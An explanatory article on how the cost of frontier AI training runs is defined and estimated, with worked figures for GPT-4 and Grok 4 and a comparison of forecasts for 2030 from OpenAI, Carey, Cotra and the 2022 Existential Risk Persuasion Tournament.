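# Forecasts of the cost of the largest AI training runs by 2030

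## What a training run costs and how the cost is estimated

Since 2018, researchers and professional forecasters have predicted how much the computing for the most expensive single AI training run will cost by some future year, most often 2030. Their forecasts range from about a hundred million dollars to hundreds of billions. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast companies will raise their spending, but much of it arises because forecasters use "cost" to mean at least three different quantities. For GPT-4, a well-studied model, the largest of the three is about twenty times the smallest.

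### Training runs and FLOP

A training run is one continuous process of fitting a single AI model to data on many chips. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During the run, the chips feed text through the model, compare its predictions with the text that follows, and adjust each parameter slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, which are the fragments a language model splits text into (about four tokens to three English words). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, processed almost 13 trillion tokens during training.

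All of this is arithmetic. One addition or multiplication counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over a run measures its training compute. The most comprehensive public record of such totals belongs to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, whose staff mostly estimate them in one of two ways. As Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, they prefer to count the operations. Passing one token through a language model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more, so

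training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

When a company has not published a model's parameter count or number of training tokens, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the hardware. It multiplies the chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that peak the run achieved, typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs because of memory and network delays. Both methods can be used for Llama 2-70B, a 2023 model from Meta. Epoch AI gets 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP from its 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, and 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from 1.72 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation.

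Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A single high-end graphics card running at full speed would need some 19,000 years to do this, so companies spread the work over thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the computing cost of models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at their release. Hardware made up most of this cost, with an average of 44 percent going on the chips themselves, 29 percent on the rest of the servers, and 17 percent on the network that joins the servers into a cluster. Electricity made up another 9 percent.

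That breakdown leaves out staff pay, data-centre buildings and the purchase of training data. For four models they studied more closely, Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff pay, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total development cost. Forecasts of computing cost normally omit salaries too, but a headline about what it cost to "develop" a model may well include them.

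### Three costs for one model

Companies like OpenAI and Google do not disclose precise training costs (Meyer, 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*), so outsiders estimate them in three ways.

The acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the hardware on which the run takes place:

acquisition cost = installed price per chip × number of chips.

The installed cost of a chip includes the server and network it needs to be useful. Cottier and colleagues estimated this cost by multiplying the price of the bare chip by about 1.64 for the server, then by 1.23 for the connections between servers. By this method, an Nvidia A100, which sold for $15,000 in 2020, cost roughly $30,000 installed.

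The amortised cost is the share of that purchase price which the run uses up, plus energy. A chip loses value mainly because better ones come on the market. Cottier and colleagues therefore tied depreciation to the growth of price-performance, the computing obtained per dollar of hardware, which they took to improve by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). At that rate a chip keeps about 72 percent of its value after one year. For a run much shorter than a year the formula simplifies to

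amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 + energy,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of ten. A run of 90 days uses up about 8 percent of what the hardware was worth on the first day. The energy term is the chip-hours times the chip's rated power, the fraction of that power it draws on average, an overhead for cooling and power distribution, and the price of electricity.

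The cloud-rental cost needs the least information:

cloud-rental cost = chip-hours × market price of a chip for an hour.

An estimate based on cloud prices still requires choosing which price to use, because cloud companies negotiate. Cottier and colleagues asked several for quotes, found that these could fall well below the listed prices, and used the rate for a three-year commitment, which they judged closest to what a developer would pay.

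They applied the first two methods to GPT-4. The third figure comes from Stanford HAI's *Inside The New AI Index* (2024), a summary of the university's annual survey of AI. The survey estimated costs from rental prices.

| Cost of GPT-4 | Estimate | Dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised, final training run | $40 million | 2023 | Cottier and colleagues |
| Cloud-rental, final training run | $78 million | no price year given | Stanford HAI |
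| Acquisition of the cluster | $800 million | 2023 | Cottier and colleagues |

The first and last lines differ twentyfold because the cluster lasted longer than the run, and the amortised figure includes only the cluster's cost for the months GPT-4 occupied it. The ratio depends on the length of the run and the age of the chips. If it stayed at twenty, a forecast of a $100 billion cluster and a forecast of a $5 billion run could describe the same event.

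Rental estimates were about twice as high as amortised ones on average. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) point out that rental prices already include energy and networking, and that they overstate the cost for developers who own their chips. Google is the extreme case, since it designs its own chips (TPUs) and has them made for an estimated $5,000 or so each, according to the paper. Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortised cost of $30 million for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, while Stanford HAI's figure for Gemini is $191 million.

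These estimates are imprecise. For models trained on chips that anyone can buy, Cottier and colleagues give a 90 percent range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for amortised cost and 0.5 to 2 times for acquisition cost. For GPT-4, that means an amortised cost of $12 million to $160 million and a cluster price of $400 million to $1.6 billion. The rental figure of $78 million is well inside the amortised range. Because the amortised and acquisition ranges do not overlap, measurement error is unlikely to explain the difference between the two costs.

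Cost estimates can be checked against two models whose developers published both their costs and their chip use. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues' methods give $1.5 million using rental prices and $0.7 million using amortised costs. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from an international research collaboration, cost about $3 million including experiments, of which the final run probably accounts for $1.2 million. For that run, the rental method gives $2 million and the amortised method $0.8 million. The amortised estimate was too low both times, by nearly two thirds for OPT-175B and by a third for BLOOM. Both gaps are within the stated error, but two small models are weak evidence about the largest ones.

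Cottier and colleagues recommend using amortised cost to study the economics of training and selling models over several years, and acquisition cost to estimate the capital that a newcomer would have to raise. OpenAI's GPT-4 run may have used up only $40 million of hardware and power, but it needed access to a machine worth $800 million.

### Grok 4, step by step

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the most expensive model in its cost data, at about $500 million in 2023 dollars. In a separate worked estimate, Epoch AI calculated the cost from rental prices and from depreciation, and both methods gave $490 million.

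Both calculations begin with chip-hours. Epoch AI infers that training Grok 3's successor took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, based on what xAI had made public about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how far the company scaled up.

The rental method multiplies those hours by an hourly rental price. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for that price is $1.90 to $2.20, which puts the cost between $467 million and $541 million, with a median of $490 million.

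In the depreciation method, the electricity cost is calculated from the energy the run uses. An H100 draws at most 0.7 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 for the other equipment in the cluster, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips in training run below their peak draw. Each chip-hour therefore uses about 1.28 kilowatt-hours, and 246 million chip-hours use roughly 310 gigawatt-hours. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $25 million to $62 million, roughly a tenth of the total.

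The rest is depreciation of the hardware. Epoch AI uses the pace of hardware improvement to estimate how long the chips keep their value, then charges the run for its share of that time. It prices an H100 at $28,000 in 2024, or about $56,000 with the multipliers for server and network. Under the 2024 formula, that hardware loses about $2.10 of its value per hour of use when new and $1.50 a year later. Over 246 million hours, the depreciation is between $370 million and $510 million. Power adds about $40 million, for a total of $410 million to $550 million. Epoch AI's figure of $490 million falls within that range.

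Both methods multiply an hourly cost by the same 246 million chip-hours, so any error in that figure carries over in full to both estimates. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. It does show that $2 an hour was close to an owner's costs for an H100, whereas older rental prices had reached double the amortised figure.

The chip-hours are also the least certain input to the estimate. Epoch AI warns that they rest largely on public statements from xAI, "which are often vague", and gives no uncertainty range for them. If they are accurate to within a factor of three, the margin that Cottier and colleagues allowed for chip-hours in general, Grok 4 cost between $160 million and $1.5 billion. The estimate for GPT-4 is no more certain. Epoch AI's guide to estimation uses GPT-4 as the example of a "Speculative" compute figure, a label that nominally allows an error of a factor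 of 31 in either direction.

### From compute to dollars

Most forecasts do not price a future run chip by chip. They project how much computing it will use and how cheap computing will be, and then divide:

cost = FLOP ÷ FLOP per dollar.

Training cost equals compute divided by price-performance, the number of FLOP obtained per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* applied this formula to 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. Price-performance depends on how cost is defined. For GPT-4, it was about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar of amortised cost, half that per dollar of rental, and 2.6 × 10¹⁶ per dollar of hardware bought. A forecaster who takes compute from one source and price-performance from another can therefore be wrong by a factor of twenty, even with correct arithmetic, if the price-performance figure uses a different definition of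 cost from the forecast.

Applying the identity to two successive years and dividing one by the other gives its growth form:

growth in cost = growth in compute ÷ growth in price-performance.

Training Grok 4 took about 24 times as much compute as training GPT-4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵. Each dollar of amortised cost bought about twice as much computing for Grok 4, so its training cost about twelve times as much.

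The same check works on yearly rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (version of 5 November 2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year, close to the published figure of 3.5, which is up from the 2.4 that Cottier and colleagues fitted in 2024. In orders of magnitude, the calculation is 0.70 minus 0.17, or 0.53 a year.

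The close match is partly luck, because the two inputs do not measure quite the same thing. The 1.49 figure covers a shorter period and compares the purchase prices of bare accelerators with their specified peak speed. It leaves out servers, networks, electricity and the gap between peak and achieved speed. Price-performance also improved very unevenly. It rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over sales. Epoch AI's 90 percent range is 1.36 to 1.66 for the average improvement and 4 to 6 for compute growth. Combining the extremes would allow cost growth of 2.4 to 4.4 times a year.

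Training compute can grow because companies use more chips, use better chips, or train for longer. A longer run raises the amortised and rental costs in proportion but does not change the acquisition cost, because it uses the same cluster. The three costs can therefore grow at different rates, and a growth rate for one may not apply to another.

### What "largest" leaves open

A forecast about the largest run also depends on which runs count. Companies train some models that they never release, and release others without stating how much compute they used. Epoch AI counts only models that developers have announced and whose compute it can estimate. For many commercial models, it infers the compute from test scores, a method it labels low-precision. Direct statements from companies are rare and imprecise. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost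 "a few $10M's to train". In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run, fourteen months after its release. With compute growing severalfold each year, the gap probably reflects limited disclosure more than a lack of larger runs.

The growth rates also describe groups of leading models rather than the single most expensive run. Epoch AI's compute trend covers the five largest language models at any time, and Cottier and colleagues used the top ten. One unusually bold company can change the cost of the most expensive run by itself.

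Training also has stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, teaches a model to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI's documentation defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, the general name for later training, yet its guide to estimation describes a separate column for fine-tuning. Whether to include the later stages made little difference while they were small, but it could change the estimate considerably for a model with heavy reinforcement learning. Someone who defines a run as one continuous process might also count the stages as two runs.

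Epoch AI defines the final training run as the one that produced the released version, so its cost excludes failed runs and the many smaller experiments that developers carry out first to reduce the risk of a costly mistake. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, considers such experiments essential before a company commits to a long pretraining run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing in total as its final run, and that the amortised hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development was $90 million. An abandoned run could in principle be the most expensive of its year without appearing in any list of final runs.

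Inflation has a smaller effect, though it grows with the forecast horizon. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024) republishes Epoch AI's estimates in 2023 dollars, adjusted by the US consumer price index. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, a run that cost $1 billion in 2023 dollars would cost about $1.23 billion in 2030 dollars. That difference is small compared with a factor of twenty, but it is enough to push a forecast past a round-number threshold.

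### Superforecasters, medians and intervals

Some of the forecasts come from trend lines and others from people, including superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists whom organisers selected for their accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments, and they may have no special knowledge of AI.

When many people answer the same question, organisers usually report the median forecast, which is the middle answer when all are ranked from lowest to highest. If the forecast costs differ by orders of magnitude, the median can be very different from the average. For example, if three people answer $100 million, $300 million and $100 billion, the median is $300 million and the average is above $33 billion.

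A 90 percent interval is the range that a forecaster thinks has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, normally with a 5 percent chance that the value is below the range and a 5 percent chance that it is above. If the forecaster judges uncertainty well, about nine in ten such intervals will contain the true value. The interval describes one forecaster's uncertainty, unlike the spread of medians across a group, which measures disagreement and can be small even when everyone is wrong. Intervals around a fitted trend, like the 1.36 to 1.66 for price-performance, reflect only how precisely past data determine the average rate, and do not account for the trend itself changing before 2030.

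## The first projections, from compute trends and budget ceilings, 2018 to 2021

The first projections estimated how much compute training runs would use, then converted it into dollars. Within two years of the first trend line, forecasters were also starting from the largest sum that a company or government could afford.

### OpenAI's trend line

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plotted the training compute of fifteen well-known systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play board games. OpenAI chose systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail for an estimate. It estimated compute from operation counts or from the hardware, the same two methods Epoch AI later used. For AlexNet the two methods nearly agreed, at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI aimed to be correct within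 a factor of two or three, a small error compared with the more than 300,000-fold increase in compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

Compute along the line of best fit doubled every 3.4 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which the forecasting research group published the day after OpenAI's post, quotes a doubling time of 3.5 months, and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives 3.6. All three figures imply roughly a tenfold increase each year, but over five years the fastest gives about twice as much growth as the slowest.

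OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that the amortised cost was much lower, but it did not forecast future costs. It attributed the growth in compute mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI thought absolute limits were far away because the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. But if prices had stayed constant and all the growth had come from adding chips, the cost of a $5 million cluster growing tenfold a year would have passed $1 trillion in a little over five years.

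### The reply from AI Impacts

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts in July 2018, estimated when the growth in compute would become unaffordable. Carey assumed that compute doubled every 3.5 months, and so grew tenfold every 0.97 years. Computing was getting cheaper by a factor of ten every 4 years on the long-run trend, or every 12 years on the recent one. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

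The starting cost was $10 million, for AlphaGo Zero. This was a rough estimate of what the computing had cost Google, including the experiments before the final run, which Carey put at only about $3 million. The time left then follows from

years left = years per tenfold rise × log₁₀(ceiling ÷ starting cost).

Carey estimated the spending ceiling for two kinds of buyer. The US government might spend 1 percent of GDP on one experiment, as Carey believed it had on the Manhattan Project. That was $200 billion, or 4.3 orders of magnitude above $10 million, and the trend would reach it in 5 to 6 years. Amazon and Google each had research and development budgets of about $20 billion a year. If either spent a whole year's budget on one experiment, it could keep up with the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. If specialised chips made computing a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could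 last another 3 to 4 years, so Carey gave it 3.5 to 10 years in all.

In the footnotes, Carey mistakenly uses 0.97, the number of years per tenfold rise in compute, as the number of tenfold rises per year. With the correct rate, cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and reaches the $200 billion ceiling about half a year sooner, which slightly strengthens the argument. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for five years on proven hardware. Even at Carey's slower published rates, that implied an experiment costing between $40 billion and $270 billion in 2023.

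Growth slowed much earlier. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 post that added newer models to OpenAI's chart, found that the compute used in the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. A run on the old trend line would have needed around 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The post put GPT-3's cost at $5 million to $12 million, so a run 100 times larger would have cost roughly $500 million to $1.2 billion.

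Carey was right that the trend could not last, but growth slowed while the largest runs still cost less than a thousandth of the $20 billion budget ceiling, so the ceiling was not the cause. Carey had allowed for this, calling the figures upper bounds and noting that the trend might end sooner if AI research proved less useful than expected. Later data also made the original pace look unusually fast. Hadshar cites a doubling time of about six months from a larger set of models, and Epoch AI found that dollar costs rose by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year from 2009 to 2022, well below the 0.7 to 0.9 that Carey inferred.

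### Cotra's spending forecast

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast spending as part of her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). The report estimates when someone will be able to afford enough compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world economy profoundly. That date depends on the price of computing, how efficiently algorithms use it, and how much someone will pay for a single final training run. Cotra described her numbers as "very much in flux". She valued computing at the rental price of an Nvidia V100 chip, about $1 an hour, so her forecasts are closest to a cloud-rental cost. They are in 2020 dollars and include models that companies never release.

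Cotra began with near-term forecasts. The most expensive training run in a published paper at the time was for AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra assumed that run cost roughly $1 million, according to Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021). She guessed that companies had already done unreleased runs two to eight times larger, and thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021.

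Cotra forecast that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. This required the cost to double about every six months, rising from $1 million to $1 billion in five years. She considered this consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies like Google. She also thought enthusiasm for deep learning would let several companies spend a few hundred million dollars on a run before it earned much revenue. Her forecast for 2025 was nearly thirty times the $35 million that superforecasters later gave for 2024.

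For the years after 2025, Cotra estimated what a company could raise if it thought a run might produce transformative AI, instead of extending the trend. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Large technology companies tended to have a market value about ten times their cash, close to $1 trillion, and Cotra thought one might borrow 10 to 50 percent of that value for such a project, adding another $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected these companies to become a larger part of the economy if AI kept improving. She concluded that by about 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one project.

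Cotra estimated that a project's total cost, including staff, data and many smaller experiments, would be 2 to 10 times the cost of computing for the final run. She divided a project budget of hundreds of billions of dollars by this ratio and got about $100 billion for the final run in 2040. The result could vary widely with the inputs. A $200 billion budget and a ratio of 10 would leave $20 billion for the run, while a $500 billion budget and a ratio of 2 would leave $250 billion.

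### From 2025 to 2030

Cotra's projected rise from $1 billion to $100 billion over fifteen years implies a doubling time of 2.26 years, which she described as about two years. Hadshar's comparison uses 2.5 years from 2025 onwards. Cotra reviewed the comparison and accepted that figure as a reasonable reading of her model.

| Doubling time | Final run in 2030 | Final run in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $5.7 billion | $181 billion |
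| 2.26 years | $4.6 billion | $100 billion |
| 2.5 years | $4.0 billion | $64 billion |

Cotra's method therefore implies that the chips for the largest run of 2030 would cost about $4 billion to $6 billion to rent. GPT-4's cluster cost about ten times as much to buy as its chips cost to rent for the final run. If that ratio held, the 2030 run would need hardware that costs $40 billion to $60 billion to buy.

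The 2030 figure depends more on the 2025 forecast than on the elaborate estimate for 2040, because 2030 is a third of the way from 2025 to 2040. Raising only the 2040 figure tenfold roughly doubles the 2030 cost, while raising only the 2025 figure tenfold multiplies it by 4.6.

In an August 2022 update, Cotra wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" because a market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard. Grok 4, the most expensive known run from 2025, cost about $490 million, so her original forecast was too high by a factor of two or somewhat more, at least for the runs that outsiders know about.

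The same update moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, partly because she had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. Newer chips were two to three times better value, large customers paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and developers were getting about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together, these corrections raised her estimate of computing per dollar nearly tenfold. The largest run could therefore use more compute even if her doubts about spending were right.

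### The Manhattan and Apollo comparisons

Cotra expected spending to keep doubling only until a single run cost about 1 percent of the largest national economy's GDP. After that, the cost could grow only as fast as that economy, at an assumed 3 percent a year. Like Carey, she based the cap on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

Carey and Cotra measured the Manhattan Project and Apollo differently. Carey put the Manhattan Project at 1 percent of annual GDP at its peak and NASA during Apollo at about 0.5 percent. Cotra put the Manhattan Project at 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo at 3.6 percent, spread over its four peak years, for yearly averages of roughly 0.3 and 0.9 percent. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* later calculated peaks of 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project and 0.8 percent for NASA, equivalent to about $122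 billion and $244 billion in today's economy. Carey's figure for the Manhattan Project is probably too high because its source divides three years of project costs by one year's GDP.

By Epoch AI's figures, a run costing 1 percent of GDP would exceed the peak annual spending of either programme. Those programmes also paid for factories, rockets and large workforces, whereas Cotra's cap covers only the computing for one run. But the exact percentage hardly matters for 2030, because 1 percent of US GDP would be nearly $300 billion by then if the economy grew at the 3 percent a year she assumes. That is about fifty times the highest 2030 figure in the table.

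### Extending a trend or working back from a budget

These early projections combine two methods that later forecasters also use. One is to measure how fast cost or compute has grown and assume it will continue to grow at that rate. The other is to estimate the cost of a run from how much a company or government could pay. Carey extended the trend until it reached a budget limit. Cotra relied on the trend until 2025 and on budgets after that.

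Extending a trend requires few assumptions about companies' motives, and over a year or two it is hard to improve on. Its great weakness is that past growth is a poor guide to when growth will stop. At Carey's rates, the cost of an experiment would rise from $10 million in 2018 to over $4,000 trillion in 2030, dozens of times world economic output. A forecaster has to judge when growth will slow, because it can't be determined from the data. The causes of past growth are also not always clear. Heim points out that part of the rise in compute came from the switch to graphics chips, which suit neural networks far better than general-purpose processors do. Developers could make that switch only once. OpenAI's choice of prominent, compute-intensive systems may also have made its trend line steeper, because AlphaGo Zero was exceptionally large for its time.

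A budget ceiling limits a forecast to what someone could finance, which may be more than anyone would choose to spend. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* objects to Cotra's forecast on this ground, arguing that a clear incentive to build transformative AI seems to give an upper bound for spending rather than a median. Heim, who had warned that the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than US GDP by the mid-2030s, made a similar point to Fortune in 2024, saying that a model's capabilities would have to be "quite good" for one run to be worth 1 percent of GDP. A company that can borrow $500 billion will do so only if it expects a return, and neither its cash nor its market value shows what return a larger model would bring. The slowdown after 2018 supports this objection, since Google and Amazon could have afforded far larger runs than anyone carried out.

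## What superforecasters and experts predicted in the 2022 tournament

Carey and Cotra each worked alone, but in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, asked dozens of people a similar question in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on threats to humanity. Both groups' median forecasts of the cost of the largest AI experiment in 2030 fell between about $100 million and $180 million. Cotra's method implies $4 billion to $6 billion for the same year, roughly twenty to sixty times as much.

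### How the tournament worked

Most of the tournament concerned catastrophes, such as the chance that nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI would kill a large part of humanity by 2100. Participants also forecast dozens of shorter-term quantities, including the price of computing and the cost of AI experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wanted to learn whether people who forecast the near future accurately tend to hold particular views about the distant future, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament's forecasts, counts 59 questions. FRI counts 172, probably because it treats each date as a separate question.

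Participants went through four stages. They first forecast alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the two groups exchanged arguments and tried to persuade each other. They did all of this in writing, and FRI asked each team to summarise its members' arguments in a "rationale".

Accuracy is hard to reward when the outcome is decades away. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued a few months earlier that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. To address this, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. FRI is testing whether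 these two skills are early signs of good long-range forecasting.

Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and 19 percent of superforecasters and 51 percent of experts dropped out, according to a reader's comment on FRI's announcement. One participant who commented there recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback. The experts were an unusual sample, since about 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters.

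### Question 46

The forecasts of AI spending come from question 46, "How much will be spent on compute in the largest AI experiment", which had deadlines at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. For each date, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. FRI then took the median of each percentile across a group. A group's 95th percentile, for example, is the median of its members' 95th percentiles, and some members gave much higher figures.

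"Spent on compute" excludes salaries but could mean any of the three costs. Judging by the teams' starting figures, the forecasts are closest to a cloud-rental cost and are not comparable with the price of a cluster. One team wrote that training costs had been stuck around $10 million for several years, and another put GPT-3 at $4.6 million, which is roughly what renting the chips would have cost. The question gives no price year, but FRI specified 2021 dollars for question 47, on the price of computing, so that is the natural reading here too.

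If no authoritative source exists at a deadline, a panel of experts will decide the answer. The question includes unreleased models, but participants seem to have overlooked or misunderstood this. Hadshar found no sign that they had allowed for larger unreleased runs, and FRI's summary of their arguments lists secrecy as a reason for lower forecasts. Secrecy would lower the answer only if the question covered just publicly known experiments. Applying Cotra's factor of two to eight for unreleased runs would raise the superforecasters' 2024 median to between $70 million and $280 million, still well below her $1 billion for 2025.

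### The forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050

For the end of 2024, the median superforecaster expected the largest experiment to cost $35 million, with a 5th percentile of $10 million and a 95th of $70 million. The experts' median was $60 million.

In *Language models surprised us*, Cotra and Piper (2023) give a range of $100 million to $180 million for the two groups' 2030 predictions, but don't say which group gave which figure. The lower figure is probably the superforecasters', since their prediction for 2024 was also lower. The superforecasters' median for 2050 was about $300 million, less than Grok 4 cost to train in 2025.

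Some participants expected even less. One team's median for 2024 was $25 million. FRI's summary of the arguments for lower forecasts covered those below $40 million for 2024, below $110 million for 2030 and at most $200 million for 2050. A forecaster near the top of all three ranges would have expected spending to less than double between 2030 and 2050.

Of the tournament's 169 participants, only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered the questions on computing costs and algorithms behind these medians. Five to seven of those experts specialised in AI. Others studied existential risk in general, and about a third worked in fields such as biosecurity, nuclear weapons or climate change. Hadshar judged the AI specialists too few to analyse separately and pooled all the experts. The $60 million figure therefore mostly reflects the views of people who did not work on AI, and with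 so few respondents, two or three different answers could have moved it noticeably.

Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Cotra and Piper's post, pointed out from the tournament's charts that the gap between the groups narrowed after discussion. The experts started much higher than the superforecasters and came down, while the superforecasters rose a little. Forecasts moved less on existential risk, the tournament's main subject. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views on it. Half the experts left the tournament, so part of the fall in their median may have happened because those with high forecasts were more likely to leave, rather than because experts changed their minds.

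### The growth these forecasts imply

Hadshar converted the forecasts into growth rates so that they could replace the spending assumptions in two models of AI timelines. The formula for the doubling time is

doubling time = years between the forecasts ÷ log₂(later cost ÷ earlier cost).

The superforecasters' median forecasts rise from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. That is a factor of 8.6, or 3.1 doublings in 26 years, so spending doubles every 8.4 years. The same calculation works for the low and high forecasts. The 2050 amounts in the table are rounded and follow from the 2024 forecasts and the published doubling times.

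| Superforecasters' group figure | End of 2024 | End of 2050 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $10 million | $50 million | 11.2 years | 6.4% |
| Median | $35 million | $300 million | 8.4 years | 8.6% |
| 95th percentile | $70 million | $1 billion | 6.7 years | 11% |

For all experts, annual spending growth ranges from 5.7 percent at the 5th percentile to 19.5 percent at the 95th. Over 26 years, spending would grow about fourfold at the lower rate and about a hundredfold at the higher rate.

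These ranges understate the participants' uncertainty about growth. The superforecasters' 11 percent is the annual growth from a high forecast for 2024 to a high forecast for 2050, but spending could also start low and end high. Going from $10 million in 2024 to $1 billion in 2050 would take growth of 19 percent a year.

A single rate for the whole period is also misleading because the superforecasters expected spending to grow faster before 2030 than after. If their 2030 median was $100 million, they expected growth of about 19 percent a year until 2030 and under 6 percent a year afterwards. If it was $180 million, the early rate was about 31 percent. The doubling time of 8.4 years therefore understates the growth they expected this decade, and using it to calculate their 2030 forecast would give $57 million.

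Even the higher early rate is below the range of growth rates in Epoch AI's Direct Approach, an interactive model from May 2023 that estimates when transformative AI will arrive. By default, spending in the model starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows by 34 to 91 percent a year (an 80 percent interval). At those rates, the largest run of 2030 would cost between $470 million and $5.7 billion. The top of that range is close to the result of Cotra's method.

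The Direct Approach range was itself low by historical standards. Epoch AI's trend for 2009 to 2022 shows costs more than tripling each year, a growth rate well over twice the highest in the model's interval. The participants were therefore forecasting a sharp break with the past, which the comparison with the Direct Approach understates.

### The effect on Cotra's timeline model

Cotra's model compares the compute someone could afford in a given year with a wide range of estimates of what transformative AI would need. Hadshar replaced five of the model's inputs with figures from three tournament questions and left the estimates of required compute unchanged.

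| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (2024) |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the compute a task requires to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Some of these differences arise because participants and Cotra were estimating different things. Participants forecast the retail price of a chip at its release, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Superforecasters looked more optimistic than Cotra about algorithmic progress, but they forecast it only for image classification and only until 2030. Cotra expected faster progress on such narrow tasks than towards transformative AI.

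With Cotra's own inputs, the model gives a 46 percent chance that someone can afford the required compute by 2050. With the superforecasters' medians, the chance falls to about 20 percent, and the median date for transformative AI moves from 2050, Cotra's original estimate, to about 2090. Their low and high forecasts give chances of 7 and 32 percent by 2050. The experts' medians give similar results. Of the tournament forecasts, only the experts' most aggressive ones give a higher chance by 2050 than Cotra's inputs, at 51 percent.

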